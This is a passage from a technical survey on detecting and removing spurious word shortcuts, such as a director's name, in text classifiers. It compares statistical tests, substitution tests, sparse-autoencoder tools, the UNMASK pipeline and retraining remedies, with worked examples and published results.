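They started with the words that had large coefficients in a logistic regression. For each sentence containing such a word, they removed the word, used BERT to represent up to five words on either side as numbers, and searched for the most similar context in a sentence without the word. They then averaged the difference between the labels:

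τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y(s) − y(s*))

Here s is one of the N sentences with the word w, s* is its closest match, and y is +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. This average is the word's estimated treatment effect, a term from medical trials.

One sentence included "smoothly under the direction of spielberg", and its match included "it works under the direction of kevin". Both were positive, so the pair contributes 0 to the average for "spielberg". In another pair, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", was negative, so the pair contributes 2 to the average for "refreshing".

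The estimate depends on how well the sentences are matched. Suppose 92% of the sentences with "spielberg" are positive, so that their labels average 0.84. If the matched sentences had nothing in common with them, about half would be positive and their labels would average 0. The estimated effect would then be 0.84. "Wonderful" would get the same estimate with the same split and equally bad matches, because τ would measure only the original correlation.

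Among eight example words with very similar treatment effects, Wang and Culotta noticed that the genuine ones tended to have closer matches than the incidental ones. They therefore trained a second logistic regression, the word classifier, to combine the effect, the similarity of the matches, the original coefficient and several related measures. Its training data were the 113 to 264 words per dataset that annotators had sorted by hand.

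The word classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.66 on Kindle reviews to 0.82 on toxic comments, and was 0.78 on film reviews (guessing would give 0.5). When trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task, it scored between 0.70 and 0.74. A developer may therefore be able to reuse labelled words instead of labelling more for each new dataset.

The word classifier mislabeled some genuine words as incidental, including "benefits" in Kindle reviews and "parasites" in toxic comments. Wang and Culotta attribute many errors to genuine words that occur too rarely to have good matches. The method is therefore probably better at flagging rare names than at recognizing rare opinion words as genuine, since both tend to have poor matches.

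The method can also miss a name before the matching stage, because for three of the four datasets it considered only words with a coefficient above 1 in absolute value. In the earlier example with the strong regularisation penalty, a name with 18 positive and 2 negative reviews had a coefficient of 0.54, so this cutoff would have excluded it.

More recent work estimates a word's effect with a neural network instead of searching for pairs. Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, studied the word "love" in IMDB reviews. They found that reviews containing the word were 18.4% more likely to be labeled positive, but estimated that the word itself adds only 2.9%. That seems plausible, because reviewers often use "love" to describe the plot.

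The method was tested by adding the word "artichoke" to some reviews and changing labels to create an effect of known size. The best design's estimates were off by an average of 10% to 22% of the true effect. With a different final layer, the network estimated an effect of 0.03 when the true effect was 0.50. On CivilComments, a design tuned for film reviews gave estimates 1.5 to 3 times too large.

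Frees and Pollack also admit that their data violates the basic assumption that comparable texts exist with and without the word. This would be a serious problem for names. A long review that mentions Spielberg usually also mentions his films and actors, so there may be no comparable review without him. For now, the method is better suited to studying a word that someone already suspects than to checking a whole vocabulary.

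### Comparing datasets and swapping words

Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling words by hand. Their procedure begins with the words that a trained BERT classifier seems to consider important. They averaged each word's attention scores, weighted by the classifier's confidence, and adjusted the result for frequency:

adjusted importance = ln(importance) − λ / ln(1 + c)

where c is the number of times the word occurs. The penalty is there because words that occur only a few times can get very high scores by accident. With λ at 8, it is 11.5 for a word that occurs once, 2.5 for one that occurs 25 times and 1.2 for one that occurs 1,000 times. Because the scores are logarithms, a name with 25 occurrences needs nearly four times the raw importance of a word with 1,000 to rank equally. The one-off word needs more than 30,000 times as much.

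This solves the problem of the one-off typo without excluding the director's name altogether. The choice of λ matters somewhat. For values from 4 to 10, any two lists of the top 50 words shared between 56% and 92% of their words.

Next, Wang and colleagues ran the same classifier on a second dataset, rescaled each dataset's importance scores from 0 to 1, and looked for words that scored much higher in the first. They compared SST-2 film reviews with Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of kitchen products with reviews of electronics. They reasoned that "great" should matter in any review, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.

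Genuine words can also be specific to one subject, such as "ambitious" for films and "delicious" for restaurants, so the last step was a substitution test. For each remaining word, the researchers collected related words from word vectors, the dictionary WordNet and the knowledge base DBpedia, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy changed when these replaced it. They dropped words whose replacement made little difference.

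In one example, a lukewarm review calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but says that this time he "just didn't do it for me". The classifier labels the review positive, but labels it negative when the name is changed to Lee or Scott.

Crowd workers then judged whether the words on the lists were incidental. The table gives the share of incidental words among the top 50 after each step.

| Texts | Important words | After comparing datasets | After swapping words |
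|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets was enough for the kitchen reviews, where many of the words were brand names. It barely helped for SST-2, perhaps because film and restaurant reviews differ in subject as much as in artifacts. Most of the improvement on SST-2 came from the substitution test. The source of the importance scores seems to matter less. With integrated gradients instead of attention, the final figures were 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp.

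These percentages measure how many of the listed words were incidental, but not how many incidental words the lists missed. The biographies of surgeons and other physicians allow a rare check for missed words, because researchers had specified in advance 12 gendered words that a classifier should ignore. The top 50 words included 9 of them.

The procedure can miss an artifact that both datasets share. Ravuru and Srivastava object that when an artifact comes from a common way of collecting labels, a reference dataset without it rarely exists. A second collection of film reviews would be a poor reference for finding "Spielberg", since critics may have praised his films there too.

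The substitution test can miss suspicious words too. If the replacement names are also associated with praise, the prediction stays the same and "Spielberg" isn't listed. The test can also miss the name if the reviews contain enough opinion words to keep the classifier's accuracy steady without it.

### Grouping texts by their highlights

Software can also help people find artifacts by summarising thousands of explanations. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) represented each text as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, with zeros for all but the text's five highest-scoring words. They then grouped texts with similar lists using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A person reads the top words of each group instead of the individual explanations.

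Ebert and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative. Four of the five groups had top words such as "terrible", "boring" and "worst". The top words of the other group were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", which came from ratings such as "3 out of 10". In this group, 98% of the reviews contained a numeric rating, and the group included half of the sample's 245 reviews with ratings. When they grouped the reviews by PMI scores instead, at most 12% of the reviews in any group had ratings, only slightly above the 10% in the whole sample.

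PMI did poorly because a token such as "3" also occurs in positive reviews, where it can be part of an ordinary phrase. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had similar results when they looked for the same artifact with counts alone. PMI put one number among its top five words, and the z-statistic put none there, though ratings did appear in its top ten. (Their training-feature attribution did much better in its best versions, but it started from reviews that all contained ratings.)

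Clustering also revealed a formatting artifact. More than 1% of the comments in a toxicity test set were automatic messages beginning with "redirect talk:", and BERT apparently treated this opening as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. PMI, which is computed from word counts, did not associate either word with the harmless label.

A rare name is much harder to find this way. If a name occurs in 0.3% of reviews, only seven or eight reviews in a sample of 2,500 will contain it, far too few to dominate one of five groups. More groups would help, but someone has to read them all. Two different names also have nothing in common in this representation. Ebert and colleagues tried another representation that places related words close together, which might put several actors' names in the same group, but they did not test whether it does.

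The same representation can help when someone starts with a strange mistake. BERT labelled the comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, although "ck" looks like a writer's initials. The most similar training texts contained swear words broken up by spaces or punctuation, so that "ck" stood alone. Ebert and colleagues examined 28 puzzling mistakes and found a likely reason for 22 of them with this method, compared with 20 using PMI, which takes less work.

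Averaging the scores by word gives a simpler list. Inserting the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments into harmless ones, one at a time, raised the probability of a toxic label by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for the top words by PMI and 6 for a published list of identity terms. The averages are therefore a good guide to which words affect the classifier, but many of those words are presumably real insults, which still have to be separated from the artifacts. The spurious score, which measures how far a word's neighbours drift during training, also ranks words by what the model has learned.

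### Filtering for names and odd words

A named-entity tagger, which marks people, places and organisations, is the obvious filter for names. It needs no labels and filters out thousands of ordinary words. It will miss suspicious words that aren't names, such as "patio" and "culture", and it may miss names in text without capital letters, such as "spielberg" in the film-review sentences.

A tagger also makes it possible to combine counts, treating "Steven Spielberg" and "Spielberg's" as one person, or all cities as one category. Suppose ten city names each occur in five reviews, four of them positive. Each name has a z of only 1.3, but together they have 40 positive reviews out of 50 and a z of 4.2. Category counts are useful because classifiers can learn links with whole categories, as BERT did when it treated unfamiliar countries and cities as signs of high and low ratings.

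For other odd words, a developer can ask a language model which of the classifier's important words seem irrelevant to the task. Little direct evidence exists on how well this works. The closest test is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where OpenAI's o1 model ranked descriptions of eight internal features by their relevance to a task. For a classifier that detects the phrase "living room", o1 ranked mentions of living rooms first and materials for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.02 in this task and 0.05 in another, while a third task apparently needed all eight.

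A language model can rate whether a word looks relevant, but it has no information about how the data was produced. It would probably flag "fit" in reviews of car products, although the word's link to the label is real. BART's zero-shot estimate of oddness has the same limitation.

### Tools based on sparse autoencoders

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 use sparse autoencoders to list a network's internal features instead of words.

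HypotheSAEs, from 2025, is a method that looks for patterns in a labelled dataset. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method's three steps. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a list of features, a statistical model selects the features that best predict the label, and a language model describes what the texts with each selected feature have in common. HypotheSAEs found, for example, that restaurant reviews mentioning food safety tended to have low ratings.

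*Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown patterns, reports that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant findings than word sequences, topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and that people rated its findings as more helpful. However, HypotheSAEs analyses the dataset, as PMI does, so it can't show what a particular classifier has learned.

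The 2026 version adds the option to select features while accounting for facts the researcher already knows. A developer working with film reviews, for example, could account for genre. A feature that predicts the label only because critics liked the dramas in the collection more than the comedies should then become less prominent.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that starts from a trained classifier. A sparse autoencoder splits the classifier's activity into features, and SAEfarer ranks each feature by the classifier's predictions and mistakes on the texts that activate it. A user can find, for example, which features go with science articles that the classifier mislabels as business news. In the paper's example, the autoencoder split the activity of a BERT news classifier into 6,144 features. One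 responded to mentions of two Nintendo consoles, so a feature can be almost as specific as a name.

Five doctoral students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the features. Many features also activated weakly on less relevant words. One for the Space Shuttle, for example, activated weakly on "shuttled". The students saw only short excerpts, so when a feature was associated with many errors, they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the original label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues also stress that the rankings show correlations, not causes.

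The descriptions of features can be wrong too. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested their descriptions before using them. A language model wrote each description from ten texts, then used it to guess how strongly the feature would respond to 50 others. They kept only features for which the correlation between the guesses and the real responses met a cut-off of 0.7.

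Dugan and colleagues used the remaining features to build detectors for machine-written text. An ordinary fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 98.0 on texts like those in its training data and 75.2 on a test set from other sources. A detector built on features of the original language model, before fine-tuning, scored 91.0 and 92.2. One built on features of the fine-tuned detector scored 96.8 and 75.4, so it had the same weakness on new sources. That makes it less useful as a detector but more useful for finding out what the fine-tuned detector had learned.

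Someone looking for artifacts should keep the features that fail the description test, because a classifier can rely on a feature that nobody can describe well. These features may include unusual formatting or mixtures of unrelated names.

It is unclear how well any of these tools would find a rare name. A name that occurs a few dozen times may have no feature of its own, and a general feature for film directors would combine names associated with opposite labels. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the search by selecting features using a classifier trained to predict the spurious signal, which works only if someone already knows what that signal is.

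### Choosing a method

The table compares the main options.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | Labelled texts | Common words with weak links | Sorting out one-off words |
| z-statistic with Bonferroni | Labelled texts | Names in fewer than about 20 texts | Sorting out genuine words |
| Exact test with false-discovery control | Labelled texts | Some rare names | More chance words to check |
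| Matching and a word classifier | About 100 to 300 labelled words and a text-embedding model | Words with small coefficients | Labelling words and finding a match for every sentence |
| Comparing datasets and swapping words | A trained classifier, a second dataset and a source of related words | Artifacts shared by both datasets | Running the classifier again for every replacement |
| Clustering by highlights | A trained classifier and a reliable attribution method | Names in few texts, patterns of word order | Explaining every text and reading the groups |
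| Sparse autoencoders | A trained autoencoder and a language model | Names without a feature of their own | Training, writing descriptions and checking them |

No study has compared all of these methods on the same data, so the differences in what they miss are partly inferred from how they work, not measured. For names, an exact test after tagging is a strong starting point. With 500 names and a threshold of 0.01, chance would add at most about five names to the list. The list would include the director with 20 positive reviews out of 25, as well as a name with as few as eight reviews if all had the same label.

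That list can't include incidental words such as "patio", names whose influence comes from pretraining, or combinations of words. Averaged attribution scores from the trained classifier can add some of these if the texts being explained contain them. A developer with a second dataset can also compare scores between the two datasets.

How long the list should be depends mainly on how the words will be checked. If people must read example sentences for every word, even 50 words may be too many. If software can run a substitution test on each word, a false alarm wastes only a little computing time, while a name left off the list is never tested. In that case, a lenient threshold makes more sense than the Bonferroni correction.

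## How can one confirm that a model uses a suspicious word, and what changes when it is removed?

A word can be linked to a label in the training data without having much effect on the trained classifier, because other words may already account for the label. Two networks trained on the same data can also rely on different patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns linked to labels in the MNLI sentence pairs and found that BERT relied on three that had no clear effect on RoBERTa. Counting words couldn't have revealed this difference, because the counts were the same for both networks.

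A test of whether a classifier uses a name has to be run on the exact classifier that people will use, because even copies of one network can behave differently. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) trained ten copies of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SST-2, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Nine copies scored between 94.2% and 95.1% on held-out sentences, and the researchers left the weaker tenth out of their main analysis. On tests of specific abilities, such as handling negation, the nine often had similar error rates but mostly failed on different sentences.

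### A substitution test for a name

The most direct check is to change the name and nothing else. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, turned this idea into a set of standard measurements. For a name such as "Spielberg", a test could go as follows:

1. Collect texts in which the name and the true label disagree, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg.
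2. Choose several substitute names of the same gender and length in tokens, with no strong link to either label in the training data.
3. Replace every mention of the name, including possessives, with each substitute in turn.
4. For each text, subtract the average probability with the substitutes from the probability with the original name.
5. Count how many predicted labels change.
6. Make random edits of a similar size to the same texts, and compare the results.

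The average effect over N texts and K substitutes is

effect = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ) − (1/K) Σₖ p(xᵢₖ) ]

where p is the probability of the label that the name suggests, xᵢ is an original text, and xᵢₖ is the same text with substitute k.

The toy classifier gives "spielberg" a weight of +1.6. Suppose three substitutes for it have weights of +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Suppose also that the random edit replaces "film" (+0.1) with "picture" (−0.05). The table shows the probability of a positive label for five negative reviews.

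| Sum of the other words' weights | With "Spielberg" | Average with substitutes | Drop from the swap | Drop from the random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| −0.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| −1.3 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| −2.0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| −3.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Swapping the name lowers the probability by 0.30 on average and changes three of the five labels. The random edit lowers it by 0.03 and changes none, so this classifier relies on the name.

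The effect is smallest in the last review, where strong opinion words leave the name little influence on the prediction. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toxicity classifier, where names changed the scores of highly toxic comments less than those of milder ones (a correlation of −0.48). A test that used only glowing reviews of Spielberg's films could therefore miss the shortcut.

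Five reviews are enough to illustrate the calculation, but detecting a small effect takes many more. If the drops varied as much as they do here, an average drop of 3 percentage points would need about 130 reviews to reach three standard errors, and there may not be that many negative reviews that mention Spielberg.

One can test whether a model reacts to a name by putting the name into other texts. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and 0.36 to 0.42 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. They estimated that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label because of a name. Ordinary names would probably have less effect, since these figures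 attract strong opinions.

### What can go wrong with a swap

The substitutes may have associations of their own. The toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, so a test of Timberlake's name with Rihanna's as the only substitute would measure the effect of her name as much as his. Using many substitutes reduces this problem. *What's in a Name?* (2020), which tested BERT models on tasks such as question answering, replaced the names in each text 50 times with random draws from a list. Fifty different substitutes also allow a simple significance test. If "Spielberg" were not special, it would have only a 1 in 51 chance of getting the highest average probability.

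An unfamiliar substitute can also change the output just by making the text unusual. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) replaced people's names with common names from particular countries, keeping the gender the same. It compared the changes in the classifiers' outputs with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Someone testing a famous American name could make the same comparison, or at least choose substitutes that are about as common in the training texts.

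Language models often split rare names into several tokens. If the substitute has fewer tokens, every later word changes position, which is one reason to match the token count. An explanation method may also highlight only part of a split name. In one review, Head-based Token Attribution, the method of Eshuijs and colleagues, gave its top score to "ino", the end of "Tarantino". In another, integrated gradients gave its top score to "ere", from "Gere". A program that replaced only the highlighted token would leave the rest of the name in place.

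Other words may carry the same cue. A review that mentions Spielberg may also mention "Steven", "Jaws" or "E.T.", and a classifier can still use those after the surname is removed. A small effect from removing the surname therefore does not rule out a shortcut. Replacing all the related words together gives a fuller estimate, though it also changes more of the text. If the classifier reacts to any director's name, swapping one director's name for another will change nothing, so replacing the name with "the director" is a better test.

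Some name swaps change the meaning of a sentence. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. Reviews that use a name for comparison don't belong in the test unless someone checks the correct label after each swap.

Finally, a changed label proves little if the prediction was close to the threshold. In one example from *Double Perturbation* (2021), changing the director's surname from Birot to Benoit moved the prediction from 54% positive to 53% negative. In another, replacing "and" with "or" lowered the probability of a positive label from 80% to 53%, a larger shift than the surname caused. A search program found these edits, so most random edits would have less effect. Still, without step 6, a tester could mistake general instability for reliance on the name.

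### UNMASK: automated proposals and edits

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, automates both the search for suspicious patterns and the test of the model. First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as an executable rule, for example one that returns "true" if a review contains "superb" or "excellent". A program can then apply the rule to every text in the same way.

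For MNLI, this produced 625 patterns. UNMASK merged near-duplicates, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the rules matched their descriptions. UNMASK tested the 172 remaining patterns statistically on 70% of the texts, then retested those that passed on the other 30%. To pass, a pattern had to occur in at least five texts and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. UNMASK then kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

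UNMASK screens for reliance using texts that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. If the model predicts the suggested label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern, the pattern moves to the edit test. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being given the intended answer. UNMASK counts the pattern as used if the edits lower the model's probability for the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

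A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from MNLI and CivilComments and judged that 94 had kept the correct label. A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees.

Nine of the ten MNLI patterns passed for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the patterns, with the average change in BERT's probability in percentage points.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT | Models that relied on it |
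|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in both sentences | follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Is" or a similar word first, "no" or "none" second | contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
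| "Always" or a similar word first, "never" or a similar word second | contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | not shown for either |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to the effect on BERT. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test, but the test used only 27 pairs of texts. The researchers calculated that a test this small had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The estimated drop was almost as large as the drop for negation, so BERT may still use the pattern.

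In the CivilComments data, both networks relied on all ten patterns when tested with edits that could remove several at once. A stricter test on BERT removed one pattern and kept the others, and every pattern passed except the one for interjections.

### Why UNMASK found nothing in sentiment data

UNMASK selected ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB, but only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred in enough texts for the edit test. BERT's probabilities fell by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB, and no pattern passed the test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct outcome because all 13 patterns were groups of opinion words, which a sentiment classifier should use.

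That seems right, but it doesn't explain how BERT could be almost unaffected by losing such words. The reason is probably that GPT-4o had to remove "superb" while keeping the review positive, so it had to express approval in some other way. In the toy classifier, this is like swapping a word with a weight of +2.0 for another with the same weight. IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens and usually contain plenty of other opinions. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT has learned to ignore opinion words, although the paper suggests this at one point. It also comes from a single trained classifier, and the human check of the edits did not cover sentiment.

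None of the patterns contained a name, and UNMASK would probably miss a rare name at the first step, because GPT-4o is told to look for patterns that appear in at least a few texts of a batch. If a name occurs in 0.3% of reviews, the chance that it appears in at least three reviews in a batch of 40 is about 1 in 4,000. The chance that this happens in any of the 125 batches is about 3%.

The minimum count is less of an obstacle at that frequency. A name in 0.3% of reviews would occur about 15 times in the sample, 10 or 11 of them in the first part and 4 or 5 in the second. It might just pass if every review containing it had the same label, since the rarest pattern to survive on SST-2 occurred in only about five texts of the second part. But a name in 0.1% of reviews would occur only three or four times in the first part, too few to qualify, even though some of the names that Eshuijs and colleagues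 planted already misled their classifiers at that frequency.

Later steps also tend to exclude rare names. The ranking favors frequent patterns and keeps only ten, and half of the ten SST-2 patterns were too rare for the edit test. More common names can still be detected. In RewardBench2, the collection of better and worse answers, UNMASK found that the names of the Harry Potter school houses were associated with better answers in one section. An entity tagger followed by a targeted substitution test is a better choice for checking a director's name that looks suspicious.

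### Deleting words and retraining

The simplest remedy is to delete the word from the training texts and train again. In the newsgroup study from 2016, crowd workers with no machine learning expertise chose words to delete for the classifier that used "Posting" and posters' names to separate atheism from Christianity. Each worker saw ten posts with up to ten highlighted words each and marked the words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker's deletions and showed the new highlights to other workers. The first round had ten workers and produced ten classifiers. Two more rounds, with five workers per classifier, produced 50 and then 250.

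Each worker needed 3.6 minutes on average. When the software chose posts that covered many important words, three rounds of workers removed about 200 words in total. The resulting classifiers were much more accurate than the original on outside web pages. The study did not report their accuracy on ordinary newsgroup posts. The version the researchers had cleaned themselves lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on those posts, which suggests that deleting words can make a classifier less accurate on them.

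The repeated rounds matter because a new artifact can replace a deleted one, as posters' names did once the headers were gone. The next workers saw new highlights and could delete the names too. But the workers judged words by meaning alone, so in other data they would probably also have deleted valid but unintuitive words such as "fit".

Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts that crowd workers had verified, then retrained BERT. Accuracy changed little. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on SST-2, but one trained on SST-2 fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews. On kitchen reviews that contained the shortcuts, accuracy stayed at 99.15%. The retrained classifier corrected about 24% of the original's mistakes on these reviews, so it must have made about as many new ones.

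Masking words did more harm in the biographies of surgeons and other physicians. Masking gendered words only in training narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. When the researchers masked the words in both training and testing, overall accuracy recovered to 97.3% and the gap widened again to 4.6 points. Other words may still have revealed the person's gender, but the researchers did not check which words the retrained classifiers relied on.

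### Training on reversed reviews

Another approach keeps the incidental word and adds training texts in which it appears with the opposite label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, used a program to replace the words that determine the correct label with their antonyms and reverse the label. The negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes positive when "interesting" replaces "boring". Across the two versions, "free" appears once with each label, so it becomes less predictive of either.

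The program found genuine words by looking for very similar texts with opposite labels. It chose 32 words for IMDB, and human annotators considered 27 of them genuine. Wang and Culotta also tried longer lists written by people. They tested a logistic regression on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Training data | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, reversed | Kindle, ordinary | Kindle, reversed |
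|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Plus automatic reversals, program's word list | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Plus automatic reversals, full human word list | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Plus reversals written by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | not available | not available |

The automatic reversals improved accuracy on reversed reviews but lowered it on ordinary ones, by as much as 13.6 points for Kindle. The human-written reversals did not lower accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews, perhaps because they were more natural. Changing the strength of L2 regularisation improved accuracy on reversed reviews by at most about 2 points.

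Of these remedies, this is the only one whose published results clearly show how highlights would change. The weight of "movie" went from −0.236 to 0.028, and the weight of "good" rose from 0.231 to 0.714. In "Really good movie", the original classifier gave "movie" slightly more weight than "good" and labelled the review negative. The new one labels it positive almost entirely because of "good", so the highlight moves from "movie" to a word that expresses sentiment.

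"Free" improved much less, from −1.41 to −0.919, and would still be a prominent highlight in many book reviews, probably because the program can't reverse a review unless it contains a listed genuine word. A name would have the same problem. Suppose "Spielberg" occurs in 18 positive and 2 negative reviews, and the program can reverse 12 of the positive ones and 1 of the negative ones. The name then occurs in 19 positive and 14 negative reviews. Its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.31, but not to zero, because the reviews that the program can't reverse are mostly positive.

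### Reweighting with groups of texts

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns from UNMASK to rebalance the training data. For each pattern, they grouped the texts by label and by whether they contained the pattern. They then reduced the groups to equal size, so that the pattern no longer predicted the label, and combined the groups from all the patterns. Deep feature reweighting then retrains only the final step of the network, which turns its internal representation into a label.

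On CivilComments, the method raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group of comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier version, which required people to label the identity groups by hand, had reached 70.1% on the worst group. When the groups were based instead on the ten words with the highest PMI scores, worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, because those words were all insults and included no identity terms.

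The same remedy failed for BERT on MNLI, where accuracy fell by 3.4 points on ordinary sentence pairs and from 62.1% to 37.9% on the worst group. Training BERT alongside a simple model given only the suspicious patterns worked better. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap, and fell by at most 1.2 points on ordinary pairs.

Reweighting reduced the patterns' effect but did not eliminate it. In BERT, removing a pattern from a text changed the prediction about 62% less than before reweighting. The researchers did not report highlights for the reweighted models, so it is unclear whether genuine words or other artifacts replaced the patterns.

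Equal groups can be tiny when a name is rare. If 18 positive and 2 negative reviews mention Spielberg, each of the four groups can have only two reviews. Eight reviews are far too few to retrain even the final step, so the developer would have to collect more negative reviews that mention him or combine many names.

### Changing predictions without retraining

If retraining isn't possible, one can classify each text with several substitute names and average the scores, which Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested but did not test. The toy classifier would then label "Spielberg, boring film" correctly. With 50 substitutes, every prediction would take 50 runs, and related words such as "Jaws" would still affect the score.

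Switching off part of the network is more targeted. Eshuijs and colleagues trained a GPT-2 classifier on data with planted actors' names, then disabled the attention heads that Head-based Token Attribution had selected. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Test reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original actor | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive, actor linked to negative reviews | 62.9 | 81.4 |
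| Negative, original actor | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative, actor linked to positive reviews | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy barely changed on reviews that kept their original names. As expected, the classifier lost accuracy where the planted name had pointed to the right label. It was still 11 points less accurate on negative reviews with the favourable actor's name than on those with the original names. The name may influence the label through other parts of the network, and later heads can sometimes compensate for disabled ones.

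Accuracy on ordinary reviews held up with the selected heads turned off, which is encouraging because those heads don't respond only to names. In reviews without planted names, Head-based Token Attribution also gave high scores to words such as "good" and "bless", and to ratings such as "4/10". Its five highest-scoring words per review included 29 common sentiment words in total, the same number as LIME's, compared with 16 for integrated gradients. With the heads off, the classifier must get its information about sentiment in other ways. Eshuijs and colleagues did not recompute the highlights after turning the heads off, so the words it then relied on could be genuine sentiment words, ratings or other names.
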